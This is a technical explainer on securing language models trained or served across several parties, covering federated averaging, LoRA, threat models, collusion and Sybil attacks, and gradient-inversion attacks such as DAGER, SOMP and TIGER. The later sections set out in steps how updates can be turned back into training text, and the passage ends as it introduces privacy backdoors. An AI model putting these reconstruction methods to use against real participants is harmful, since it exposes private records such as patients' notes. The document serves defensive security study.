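# Securing language models trained or served across several parties

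## How language models are trained and run across several parties

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Usually one company trains it on data the company has gathered and runs it on machines the company owns or rents, but several parties can also do this work jointly. For example, 20 hospitals might want a model that drafts discharge summaries. No hospital has enough notes to train a good one alone, and none may share its patients' records with the others. They can instead use a method called federated learning. Each hospital downloads the same open model, trains it briefly on its own notes, and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the 20 sets of changes and sends the average back. After many rounds, all 20 hospitals share one model, and no note has left the hospital that holds it.

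Keeping the notes at each hospital does not make the system secure. *Privacy and Security Controls*, GovTech Singapore's guide to federated learning, notes that updates, logs and finished models may still reveal information if controls are weak. Because the coordinator never sees the notes, it also has little evidence to tell whether a hospital, or an intruder on its network, has sent changes meant to spoil the model.

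There is no standard design called a "federated LLM security architecture" (LLM stands for large language model). Existing proposals differ, and some conflict with each other. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes defence against malicious clients in open federated training as underexplored, and proposes lightweight classifiers that tell harmful updates from ordinary ones. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) encrypts the updates so that the coordinator can combine them without reading them. A classifier that has to read each update is of little use when the updates are encrypted, so the hospitals could not simply install both. GovTech Singapore's guide lists controls for a starter deployment, such as encrypted connections and a revocable certificate for every client. These controls suit any federated system, whatever the model.

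The phrase can mean either securing a model that several parties train or run, or sharing the security work among those parties. In the second sense, companies or phones that each hold private logs of attacks train a common detector without sharing the logs. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) gives the example of mobile security software that spots suspicious behaviour on the device, and *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) adds that each device can fine-tune the shared model further for local threats. The detector is itself a distributed model and needs the same protection as the hospitals' model, because an attacker who corrupts it weakens all of its owners at once.

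### Weights, tokens, activations and gradients

The hospitals' model has the same architecture as Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its *weights* are the roughly 8 billion numbers that determine what it computes. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for English, so a 256-token note is about 1,000 characters long.

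The model replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights and, in a step called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vectors that come out of a layer are its *activations*. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

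Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The *loss* is a number that grows as the model gives the true token less probability. The *gradient* lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A training step then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Software computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, and this order matters when different parties hold different layers.

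### One round of federated averaging

The standard rule for combining the models the hospitals train is federated averaging (FedAvg). McMahan, Moore and colleagues devised it at Google for phones, where users' typing was useful for training but too private to collect (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016).

1. The coordinator picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
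2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its own data into small batches and takes a training step on each, perhaps going through the data several times. It ends with its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends back those weights or, equivalently, their difference from $w_t$. That is its *update*.
4. The coordinator takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training examples, $n_k$ out of a total of $n$:

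$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

In the example, all 20 hospitals take part and each trains on 8 notes, so $n$ is 160 and each hospital has a weight of one twentieth. If one hospital reported 80 notes while the others reported 8, its weight would rise to 34%. The coordinator cannot see the notes, so it must either trust the reported count or ignore it.

When each client takes a single step on all its data, averaging their models gives the same result as one ordinary training step on the pooled data. With several local steps this no longer holds, because the clients' models drift apart between averages. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of this drift on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Averaging two networks gave a bad one when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss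 than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect of a shared start, since every round begins from a common $w_t$. In their experiments it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronising after every step.

### LoRA and the size of an update

Sending the whole model would be slow. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB, and each hospital would have to upload that much in every round. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it, so that an input $x$ produces

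$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 to adapt only the attention query and value matrices of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. This shrank the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

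The hospitals use rank 16 on the same two matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B the query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096. The value matrix is smaller. Its output has 8 heads of 128 numbers each, according to the configuration in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which makes 1,024. The count for each layer is therefore:

- query: $16 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$
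- value: $16 \times 4{,}096 + 1{,}024 \times 16 = 81{,}920$

Across 32 layers, the adapters contain 6,815,744 numbers, or 13.6 MB, less than a thousandth of the size of the full weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical consumer upload speed. At that speed, a hospital sends its adapters in about 2 seconds, while the full weights would take 36 minutes.

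A hospital's update may reveal patient text even though the file is small. Each hospital trains on 2,048 tokens per round, so its update contains more than 3,300 numbers per token.

LoRA also makes the averaging slightly inexact. The coordinator averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, but the model's behaviour depends on their product. Suppose each matrix were a single number, with $A = B = 1$ at one hospital and $A = B = -1$ at another. Both products are 1, but the averages of $A$ and $B$ are both 0, so their product is 0. The error is much smaller when hospitals start every round from the same $A$ and $B$, but it grows as they do more local training.

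### Who holds and sees what

The hospitals use **federated fine-tuning**. Each hospital holds the complete base model, the current adapters and its own notes. It receives the averaged adapters but never another hospital's update. It can still subtract its own contribution from the average to get the sum of the other 19 updates. With only two hospitals, this would reveal the other hospital's exact update. The coordinator never receives any notes, but unless the hospitals add protection, it sees each of the 20 updates and knows which hospital sent it. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. They also acknowledged that the coordinator must be trusted to some extent, and that in a simple model based on word counts, the gradient reveals exactly which words a person typed.

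**Data-parallel training over the internet** pools computers instead of private records. Every participant holds the whole model and trains it on a different share of the data, which is often public web text. The ordinary version of data parallelism exchanges gradients after every step, and home connections cannot keep up: Epoch AI calculates that a model of 671 billion parameters would need about 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made the exchanges rare. Each of $k$ workers takes $H$ steps alone, typically 500. The workers then average the distance each has moved from the shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$,

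$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

and a second optimiser, which carries over momentum from earlier rounds, applies this average to the shared weights. With plain gradient descent in that role, the method reduces to FedAvg.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters. It reached a perplexity (a measure of error on unseen text, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for a run that used the same computation and data but communicated 500 times as much. However, Epoch AI estimates from later scaling experiments that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation.

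A DiLoCo worker sees the full weights in every round and, in some designs, everyone else's updates too. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had all participants post compressed updates to storage that the others could read. The worker's local computation stays hidden. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) notes that DiLoCo, unlike the usual federated methods, lets each worker keep its optimiser's running statistics from one round to the next. Anyone who wanted to repeat a worker's round exactly would therefore need those statistics as well.

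**Pipeline-parallel training** divides the model itself. The hospitals could split their 32-layer model into four stages of eight layers, each about 4 GB and on a different participant's machine. The first stage processes a batch of text and sends its activations to the second, and so on to the last, which computes the loss. Gradients then travel back through the stages. At 16 bits per value, each token's activations take up 8 KB, so training on one 256-token note sends about 2 MB across each boundary between stages in each direction. Slow links are less of a bottleneck for larger models, because doubling the width doubles this traffic but quadruples the computation. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) compressed the traffic about a hundredfold to train Pluralis-8B, mostly on volunteers' consumer graphics cards.

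When a model is split into stages for training, each participant holds the weights of one stage. It sees the activations and gradients that pass between its stage and the neighboring ones, and whoever supplies the batches sees the text. Several machines usually hold copies of the same stage and average their weights. No participant needs to hold the complete model, which Avraham and colleagues present as an advantage because the contributors can keep the model's value among themselves.

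**Split serving** divides a finished model in the same way. In *Petals* (2022), the best-known system of this type, a user's computer keeps the embedding table, which takes about 1 GB for a model of the same shape as the hospitals', and finds a chain of volunteers' servers that together hold all the layers. The user's computer looks up the vectors for the prompt, sends them down the chain, and turns the output into probabilities for the next token, repeating the process for each further token. The BigScience project's site offers models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and lists speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model.

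The servers receive activations for the whole prompt rather than its text, and they store intermediate results, the attention keys and values, until the session ends. If the embedding table is public, the first server in the chain can recover the words by looking up the incoming vectors in it. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that Petals and similar systems aim for throughput and the use of spare hardware, and that privacy is not a primary goal. Its own design splits the model between a trusted local device and one untrusted cloud server.

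### Distance and distrust

Machines can be far apart and still belong to one party. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The engineering resembles an internet-wide volunteer run, and the method descends from the same 2023 paper. But Google owns all the machines, so if one sends a strange update, the likely cause is a broken chip, and the company can inspect the machine. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes the same distinction between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. A system is federated in the sense that matters for security only if the parties have separate interests and cannot inspect each other's machines. Two rival hospitals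 on the same street would meet this definition.

Multi-party training runs remain small compared with those of the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Computation for such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, used roughly $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. This puts it near the top of the range Epoch AI found for earlier runs.

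## Deciding who might attack and what to protect

A threat model is a written list of what a system must protect, who might attack it, and what each attacker can see and change. The hospitals need one before they choose any protections, since some protections rule out others and most reduce accuracy, slow the system or cost money. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from five federated projects, including one in which three US nuclear weapons laboratories trained Llama models together. It recommends following the threat model with a document that justifies each control by the threat it addresses, and another for checking, before anything leaves a site, whether the model, its metrics or its outputs are safe to release.

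### Writing the threat model

1. List the assets. Six matter in most systems: the training text, the model's behaviour, its weights, users' prompts, the answers they receive, and availability, meaning that the system keeps working. Behaviour and answers need separate entries, because a dishonest server can return a false answer from a sound model.
2. List the parties. Besides the 20 hospitals and the coordinator, these include the doctors who use the finished model, administrators with passwords, suppliers of the training software, and outsiders on the network.
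3. Write down what each party sees and what it can change. GovTech Singapore suggests going boundary by boundary, for instance between a hospital and the coordinator, and noting what crosses it, who has access and which control protects it.
4. Decide which parties may be honest-but-curious, which may be malicious, and which might work together. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way.

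In the third step, people can easily overlook what messages reveal besides their content. *Hivemind* (2026) describes a system for sharing knowledge within organisations. Its coordination server never receives the text of a query, but it still receives information about who contacted whom, when, and which subjects each pair agreed to share. Similarly, a coordinator that receives only encrypted updates knows which hospitals took part in each round and how many notes each one reported.

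The fourth step requires judgement. *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that designers can rarely be sure whether real attackers will be curious or malicious. In the same post, Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool add that the field lacks a formal model for describing such assumptions, which makes defences hard to compare.

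A well-meaning hospital counts as malicious if an intruder controls its server. A party can also be both curious and malicious. The threat model in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) includes clients that try to spoil the model and learn other clients' secrets at the same time. The hospitals could reasonably start by assuming a curious coordinator and 20 curious hospitals, with an intruder controlling two or three of the hospitals.

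### What distribution protects and what it exposes

Federated training gives some protection even without added security measures, because the training data stays where it is and there is no central store to steal. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), a guide by EU and Spanish data protection authorities, concludes that a single breach is therefore very unlikely to expose all the training data. Pipeline-parallel training protects the weights instead, since no participant needs to hold them all, but it sends activations computed from the training text to other participants' machines.

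Distribution also gives attackers more places to attack. The hospitals run 20 networks instead of one, and each round involves 20 downloads and 20 uploads. The EU guide warns that an attacker can pick the weakest site and compromise the whole system from there. Nobody can compare records across sites to check their quality. Gradient inversion may also recover training text from the updates, so the guide advises against assuming they are anonymous.

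The table shows which insiders could attack each asset if the system had no further protection. Outsiders who break into a participant's machine and suppliers who tamper with software that everyone installs are also threats in almost every cell.

| Asset | Federated fine-tuning | Data-parallel training | Pipeline-parallel training | Split serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Coordinator, from updates; hospitals and users, from the shared model | Often public; otherwise anyone who can read the updates | Whoever supplies the batches; every stage, from tokens or activations | Not in use, but the model may have memorised some |
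| Model behaviour | Any hospital, through its update; coordinator, by sending out a different model | Any worker, through its update; whoever combines the updates | Any stage, through its weights, activations or gradients | Whoever published the weights |
| Weights | All hospitals and the coordinator can copy them | All workers can copy them | Each participant can copy one stage | Each server can copy its own layers |
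| Prompts | Only the hospital where the doctor works, if each runs its own copy | Whoever later runs the model | Whoever later runs the model | First server, by looking up the vectors; later servers, from activations |
| Answers | Only the hospital where the doctor works, if each runs its own copy | Whoever later runs the model | Whoever later runs the model | Any server can alter them; the first can also read them |
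| Availability | Coordinator; any hospital that stalls a round | Coordinator or shared storage; workers that leave | Any stage whose machines all leave | Any server in the chain |

The **hospital consortium** has a few members who know each other and have signed contracts. Patient text is its most sensitive asset, and the coordinator is best placed to recover that text because it sees each hospital's update separately. The base model is public, so copying it harms no one, but the adapters should be protected in case they have memorised parts of patient notes. Sabotage is less likely than in an open system, but it could still do serious harm because all 20 hospitals would use the damaged model.

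The priorities are nearly reversed in an **open pretraining run** that anyone may join. If the training text comes from the public web, an update reveals little that is private. The organisers mainly need to protect the model's behaviour and the computing time contributed by honest participants. They cannot assume that strangers will only snoop and not interfere with training. The weights need protection only if the organisers hope to sell access to the model, in which case a data-parallel design is a poor choice because every worker has a full copy.

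For a **volunteer network that serves a model**, the main assets are prompts and answers. The weights are usually public already. Each new token goes back through the chain of servers, so if the first server can read the prompt, it can also read nearly all of the answer. Any server can change the answer by altering the activations it passes on, and the user has no simple way to notice.

### How existing frameworks divide the threats

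Published frameworks are useful for finding gaps in such a table, though the older ones concentrate on training. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) sorts attacks by target and by the attacker's role. Its only targets are the model and the training data, so it omits a volunteer network's prompts and answers. It also attributes poisoning only to participants and the reconstruction of training inputs only to the server. But a coordinator can send out a tampered model, and in runs such as Covenant-72B the participants can read each other's updates and could try to reconstruct training inputs from them.

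*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) instead sorts attackers by point of access. A malicious client sees the model in every round it joins, an analyst may see models from several training runs, and a device that uses the finished model may hold its weights or only query it. This approach carries over better to language models because a designer can add points of access, such as a server in a chain.

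Many researchers divide the field into security and privacy, as Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) did in a survey of more than 200 papers. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025), on federated fine-tuning of language models, also separates security threats, which disrupt training or plant backdoors, from privacy threats, which steal information. This division can lead researchers to overlook half of the problem. For example, *SecureGate* (2026) lists a curious server, curious partner organisations and outside eavesdroppers as the three main attackers on federated language models, but none of these sends harmful updates.

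Official guides have different gaps. GovTech Singapore's seven risks include tampered software and misuse by operators, which academic lists often omit, but its guide does not mention language models. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) covers language models in a separate half on generative AI, which adds misuse, meaning attempts to get around a model's restrictions, to the usual attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. However, malicious federated updates appear in the half on predictive AI, while the generative half mentions fine-tuning services and openly available weights as ways to gain control of a model. The generative half also notes that many predictive attacks apply to generative systems, so the hospitals should read both halves.

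*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering the last column of the table. Its threat model for hosted language models includes a provider who reads prompts, substitutes a cheaper model or overstates usage. They compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and the OWASP list of risks for language model applications. None requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. The paper mentions models split across several owners only briefly, and its main boundary is between a customer and one provider. A volunteer network also needs a boundary between each server and the next.

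### Collusion, Sybil attacks and free-riding

Parties collude when they pool what they know or coordinate what they send. Designers often assume that certain parties will not collude. The main threat model in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) allows clients to collude with each other but not with the server, on the grounds that large, closely regulated organisations tend to run servers. An appendix drops this assumption and considers a server that colludes with every client but one.

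Several protections in later sections stop working once enough parties collude:

- Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. If 19 of the 20 hospitals tell the coordinator what they sent, subtraction reveals the last hospital's update. Protocols that cope with dropouts usually have a lower limit. If any 14 hospitals can jointly rebuild a missing hospital's secrets, a coordinator allied with 14 hospitals can unmask anyone.
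- Some protocols, including the one in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, divide the coordinator's job between two servers. Privacy fails if those two collude, however many clients there are.
- For differential privacy, each hospital can add a twentieth of the required noise. Ten colluding hospitals can subtract their own noise from the total, which leaves the other ten with half the intended noise variance.
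- Robust aggregation needs an honest majority or more. A plain average tolerates no malicious hospitals, because one can shift it by any amount. The median of 20 values lies between the 10th and the 11th, so nine colluders cannot push it outside the honest hospitals' range but ten can. Krum's guarantee for 20 participants covers at most eight malicious ones. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) adds that it is still an open question whether such guarantees for the median and trimmed mean hold at the scale of language models.
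- A model split into four stages stays divided only until one participant from each stage shares its weights. Four colluders are enough, even among hundreds of participants.

These limits all refer to numbers of parties, but a system can count only identities. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many parties. If an intruder registers 20 false hospitals beside the 20 real ones and reports 8 notes for each, the intruder controls half of the average. The coordinator could also use false hospitals to defeat secure aggregation. It would invent 19 hospitals, admit one real hospital to the round, and subtract the 19 made-up updates from the total to recover the real one. Sybil attacks also make repeating work a weaker check. If one attacker owns half of a network's 200 servers, a user who compares results from two randomly chosen servers will get both from the attacker about a quarter of the time.

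A free-rider takes the shared model without doing its share of the work. For example, a hospital could save computing time by returning small random numbers instead of a trained update. Such an update may do little damage, which makes it hard to notice. Free-riding is more tempting when participants are paid, and a free-rider with many Sybil identities can collect many payments. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* notes that some schemes pay for computing time and others for each participant's estimated contribution to the model's quality, and that these estimates depend on the rule for combining updates.

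### Identity, admission and encrypted channels

Every limit on collusion depends on knowing who the participants are. The hospitals can prove their identities with certificates. Each hospital generates a secret key that never leaves its machine, and an authority that the consortium trusts signs a certificate linking the matching public key to the hospital's name. The hospital and the coordinator then connect through mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS, which secures websites, encrypts the connection and lets the client check the server's certificate, and mutual TLS also has the server check the client's certificate. GovTech Singapore advises recording each certificate's owner and expiry date, and not relying only on lists of permitted network addresses.

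A hospital can still hold a valid certificate after its permission to take part has ended. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) focuses on participants with working credentials whose approval has expired or who try to do more than their role allows. It proposes checking approval at every action and refusing the action if the check fails.

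NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used framework for federated learning, combines these controls. According to NVIDIA, it uses certificates for identity, gives each user a role, encrypts connections and logs every command. Each hospital also sets its own rules about who may run which jobs on its machines, and the central server cannot override them. For example, a hospital can require that noise be added to every update that leaves, whatever the job's settings. These rules matter because a training job is code from elsewhere that runs next to patient records.

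Local rules protect each hospital's machines and data, but all 20 hospitals load the model that the coordinator sends, so an intruder at the coordinator can still tamper with all their copies. NVIDIA's claim that this arrangement ensures "no single point of compromise can affect the entire system" is therefore too strong.

The hospitals must also decide whose code to trust. Kotevska and colleagues point out that separate reviews at every site duplicate work, while one central reviewer becomes a bottleneck and a single point of trust. They favour a system in which several reviewers sign each application and every site chooses which reviewers to trust.

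Admission is harder to control in an open run. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, one attacker can always pose as many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions such as all participants having similar resources. Keeping the member list on a blockchain does not remove the need for such an authority. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a shared ledger to reject unregistered identities, but it assumes that whoever issues the credentials is honest and keeps the signing key safe. An open run without a trusted issuer can require a deposit or a test of computing power for each identity, but an attacker with enough money or computing power can still create many false ones.

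## How model updates reveal training text

Certificates and admission rules control who can take part in training, but they do not limit what an admitted party can learn from the updates. In *gradient inversion*, an attacker reconstructs training text from the update it produced. The coordinator or another hospital can do this while following the protocol exactly, so nobody else would notice.

Published attacks recover whole sentences, word for word, from updates to models with billions of parameters. Most of these results come from full fine-tuning on short texts, whereas the hospitals use LoRA on 256-token notes. This difference protects the hospitals from the attacks a curious coordinator could run today, but it protects them much less from a malicious coordinator.

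### Why a gradient contains text

Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of the $T$ tokens in a batch and one column for each of the $d$ hidden dimensions. The layer computes $Y = XW$, and the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

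Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. The attacker does not know the multipliers, which come from $\partial L/\partial Y$, but every column must lie in the *span* of the token vectors, the set of all their weighted sums.

Suppose the hidden width is 3 and the text has two tokens. Their vectors span a plane through the origin, and every column of the gradient lies in that plane. Two columns that point in different directions determine the plane. The attacker can then check which words in the vocabulary have vectors on it, since the vector of a word that was not in the text would lie there only by coincidence. With a third token, the vectors usually span the whole space, so every word passes the check and the attacker learns nothing from it.

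### Testing every word in the vocabulary

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, used this geometry to recover whole batches of text exactly. For a model like Llama, the attack has two stages:

1. The attacker takes the gradient of the first layer's query matrix and calculates the span of its columns. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures the distance $\lVert z - Pz \rVert$ from the token's vector $z$ to its projection $Pz$ onto that span. Tokens at a distance close to zero were in the batch.
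2. The attacker then works out the order. A vector that enters the second layer depends on its own token and all earlier ones. The attacker extends a partial sentence with each recovered token in turn, runs the result through the first layer, and keeps the extension if the new vector lies in the span of the second layer's gradient.

In tests on GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, Petrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to 128 sequences with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores above 99%. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between recovered and original text in single tokens, and ROUGE-2 measures it in pairs of adjacent tokens. A related score, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

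The test works only when the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden width. Suppose the hospitals fine-tuned all their model's weights and took one training step per round. One hospital's 8 notes contain 2,048 tokens, half the hidden width of 4,096, so the coordinator could apply the test to that hospital's update. At 4,096 tokens, the span would normally fill the whole space and the test would stop working. Larger models are easier to attack in this respect because they are wider, so the test works on larger batches.

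### Separating mixed samples

A large batch makes the second stage difficult long before the span fills up, because the attacker must decide which words in a pool drawn from many documents belong together. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses this by treating the update as a sum of gradients from a few unknown documents. The attack first ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradients of the separate attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention step. It then assembles many candidate texts, using a language model to favor fluent ones. Finally, it computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one.

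The last step made the most difference. On GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Li and Li attacked batches of 16 film reviews and scored 76%, compared with 32% for DAGER. (They label the scores in this comparison ROUGE-L, but the figures for smaller batches reappear elsewhere in the paper as ROUGE-2.) On Qwen3-8B, which is closer in size to the hospitals' model, the attack scored 88% on batches of eight English reviews. The attack also takes little compute. For 16 reviews on the much smaller GPT-2, it took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

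### Recovering text from noisy gradients

DAGER's test depends on distances very close to zero, so small errors make it fail. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) reports that just storing the gradients as 16-bit numbers reduced DAGER's score to zero. An operator who tested only DAGER might wrongly conclude that rounding the gradients protects the training text.

TIGER replaces the pass-or-fail test with gradual optimisation. It starts with a random vector for an unknown token, passes it through the model's first layers, and adjusts it to bring the results closer to the spans of those layers' gradients. By default, it uses 15 layers to reduce the effect of errors in any one layer, and makes 500 attempts from different starting points. It keeps the best result and looks up the nearest token in the vocabulary. With 16-bit gradients from Google's Gemma 3 4B, ROUGE-1 fell only from 99% to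 95%.

Kalikman and colleagues also added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the gradient. For a single sequence of 16 tokens, TIGER still reached a ROUGE-1 of 71% at $\sigma = 0.001$, whereas DAGER recovered nothing at any noise level. With eight such sequences in the batch, TIGER's score at the same noise level was 19%.

Differential privacy requires a limit on how much any one record or client can change the update, and noise in proportion to that limit. The experiment reports neither a limit nor a value of epsilon, so its noise gives no stated privacy guarantee. The results show that a little noise is not enough to stop the attack, but not that differential privacy fails. In a separate fine-tuning test, the model's accuracy hardly fell until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise in the attack experiments. Operators may therefore be able to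 add considerably more noise than TIGER has overcome without losing much accuracy.

### One client attacking the others

The attacks so far assume a coordinator that sees one client's update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, put an ordinary client in the attacker's role. This client receives the shared weights before and after a round, so it can calculate the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients. It then removes its own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$:

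$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

The remainder $R$ is the average gradient of everyone else. Secure aggregation does not prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only the total. The attack proceeds in a loop:

1. List the tokens that occur in the others' text. If the model has separate tables for input and output embeddings, only the rows of tokens that occurred receive a gradient in the input table, so the attacker can read the list directly.
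2. Propose sentences. The output table's gradient for each token records the contexts in which that token came next. The attacker extends partial sentences with tokens that fit these records and read fluently.
3. Check each candidate by calculating the gradient it would have produced. At least three of its tokens must match the remainder, all at nearly the same scale.
4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences from $R$ and search again.

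The subtraction exposes sentences that stronger signals had hidden. In one test, four clients each trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences and later passes found 49 more, with no false ones. Overall, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from updates with as many as four times more tokens than the hidden width. The attack also recovered names, a street address and phone numbers from Enron's emails.

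They also report that DAGER and their own reimplementation of SOMP recovered no sentence exactly, even below the hidden width. That comparison makes the older attacks look weaker than they are. A text's final token is never used to predict another token, so it leaves no trace in the gradients DAGER uses. A recovered sentence that lacks only this token counts as an exact-match failure, but the leak would be just as serious for a patient.

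In the example, the other 19 hospitals contribute 38,912 tokens per round, 9.5 times the hidden width. Shrikanth and colleagues tested up to 65,536 tokens on GPT-J-6B, which also has a width of 4,096. Recovery approached zero as the number of tokens grew, so 38,912 tokens is within the range they tested but more than the attack handles well. A smaller consortium has less protection. With nine hospitals, the other eight would contribute 16,384 tokens, four times the width.

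The length of the hospitals' notes, 256 tokens, also matters. On Pythia-160M, the attack recovered every email sentence when the length limit was 48 tokens or less. At a limit of 96, it recovered far fewer, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

The full attack also requires the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer to receive the same input, as they do in Pythia and GPT-J. In Llama, the feed-forward part receives the result of the attention step, which mixes tokens together. A reduced version of the attack works less well on such models. On Mistral-7B, which resembles Llama in this respect and has the same width, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences of at most 8 tokens.

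### What LoRA changes

The hospitals never send the gradient of the query matrix, because that matrix stays frozen. They send only the changes to $A$ and $B$. If $x_t$ is the vector of token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output for that token, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \sum_{t} \left(B^{\top} g_t\right) x_t^{\top}$$

At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows, so this gradient consists of 16 weighted sums of the token vectors. These sums span at most 16 dimensions, while the vectors of a hospital's 2,048 tokens can span far more. Even the vector of a word that occurs in the notes will almost never lie in the smaller span, so DAGER's test rejects nearly every word.

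*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER works on LoRA updates only when the batch has no more tokens than the rank. The hospitals' limit is therefore 16 tokens, or about 63 characters, rather than 4,096 tokens. SOMP and the client-side attack are weakened even more because both use gradients from feed-forward layers, which the hospitals do not train. The client-side attack also needs the gradients of the embedding tables.

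This does not prove that LoRA updates are safe. A hospital's update has more than 3,300 numbers per token, enough to encode the notes, and a curious coordinator lacks only a known method of extracting them.

Other small trainable modules have already proved vulnerable. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attacked bottleneck adapters, which compress each activation vector, apply a non-linear function and expand it again. The gradient of the adapter directly after the embedding table reveals which words occurred. The attack then arranges these words into sentences and checks them against the gradients of deeper adapters. In tests that included Qwen2.5-7B, it reached ROUGE scores above 99% on short sentences, with batches of up to 128. Chen and colleagues list LoRA as a kind of adapter in their introduction, but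 later say that the attack does not directly apply to other methods of this type.

### Models altered to leak

A malicious coordinator can avoid these limits by changing the model it sends. A *privacy backdoor* is a change to a model that makes its updates reveal the training data. It differs from an ordinary backdoor, which makes the finished model misbehave when its input contains a trigger.

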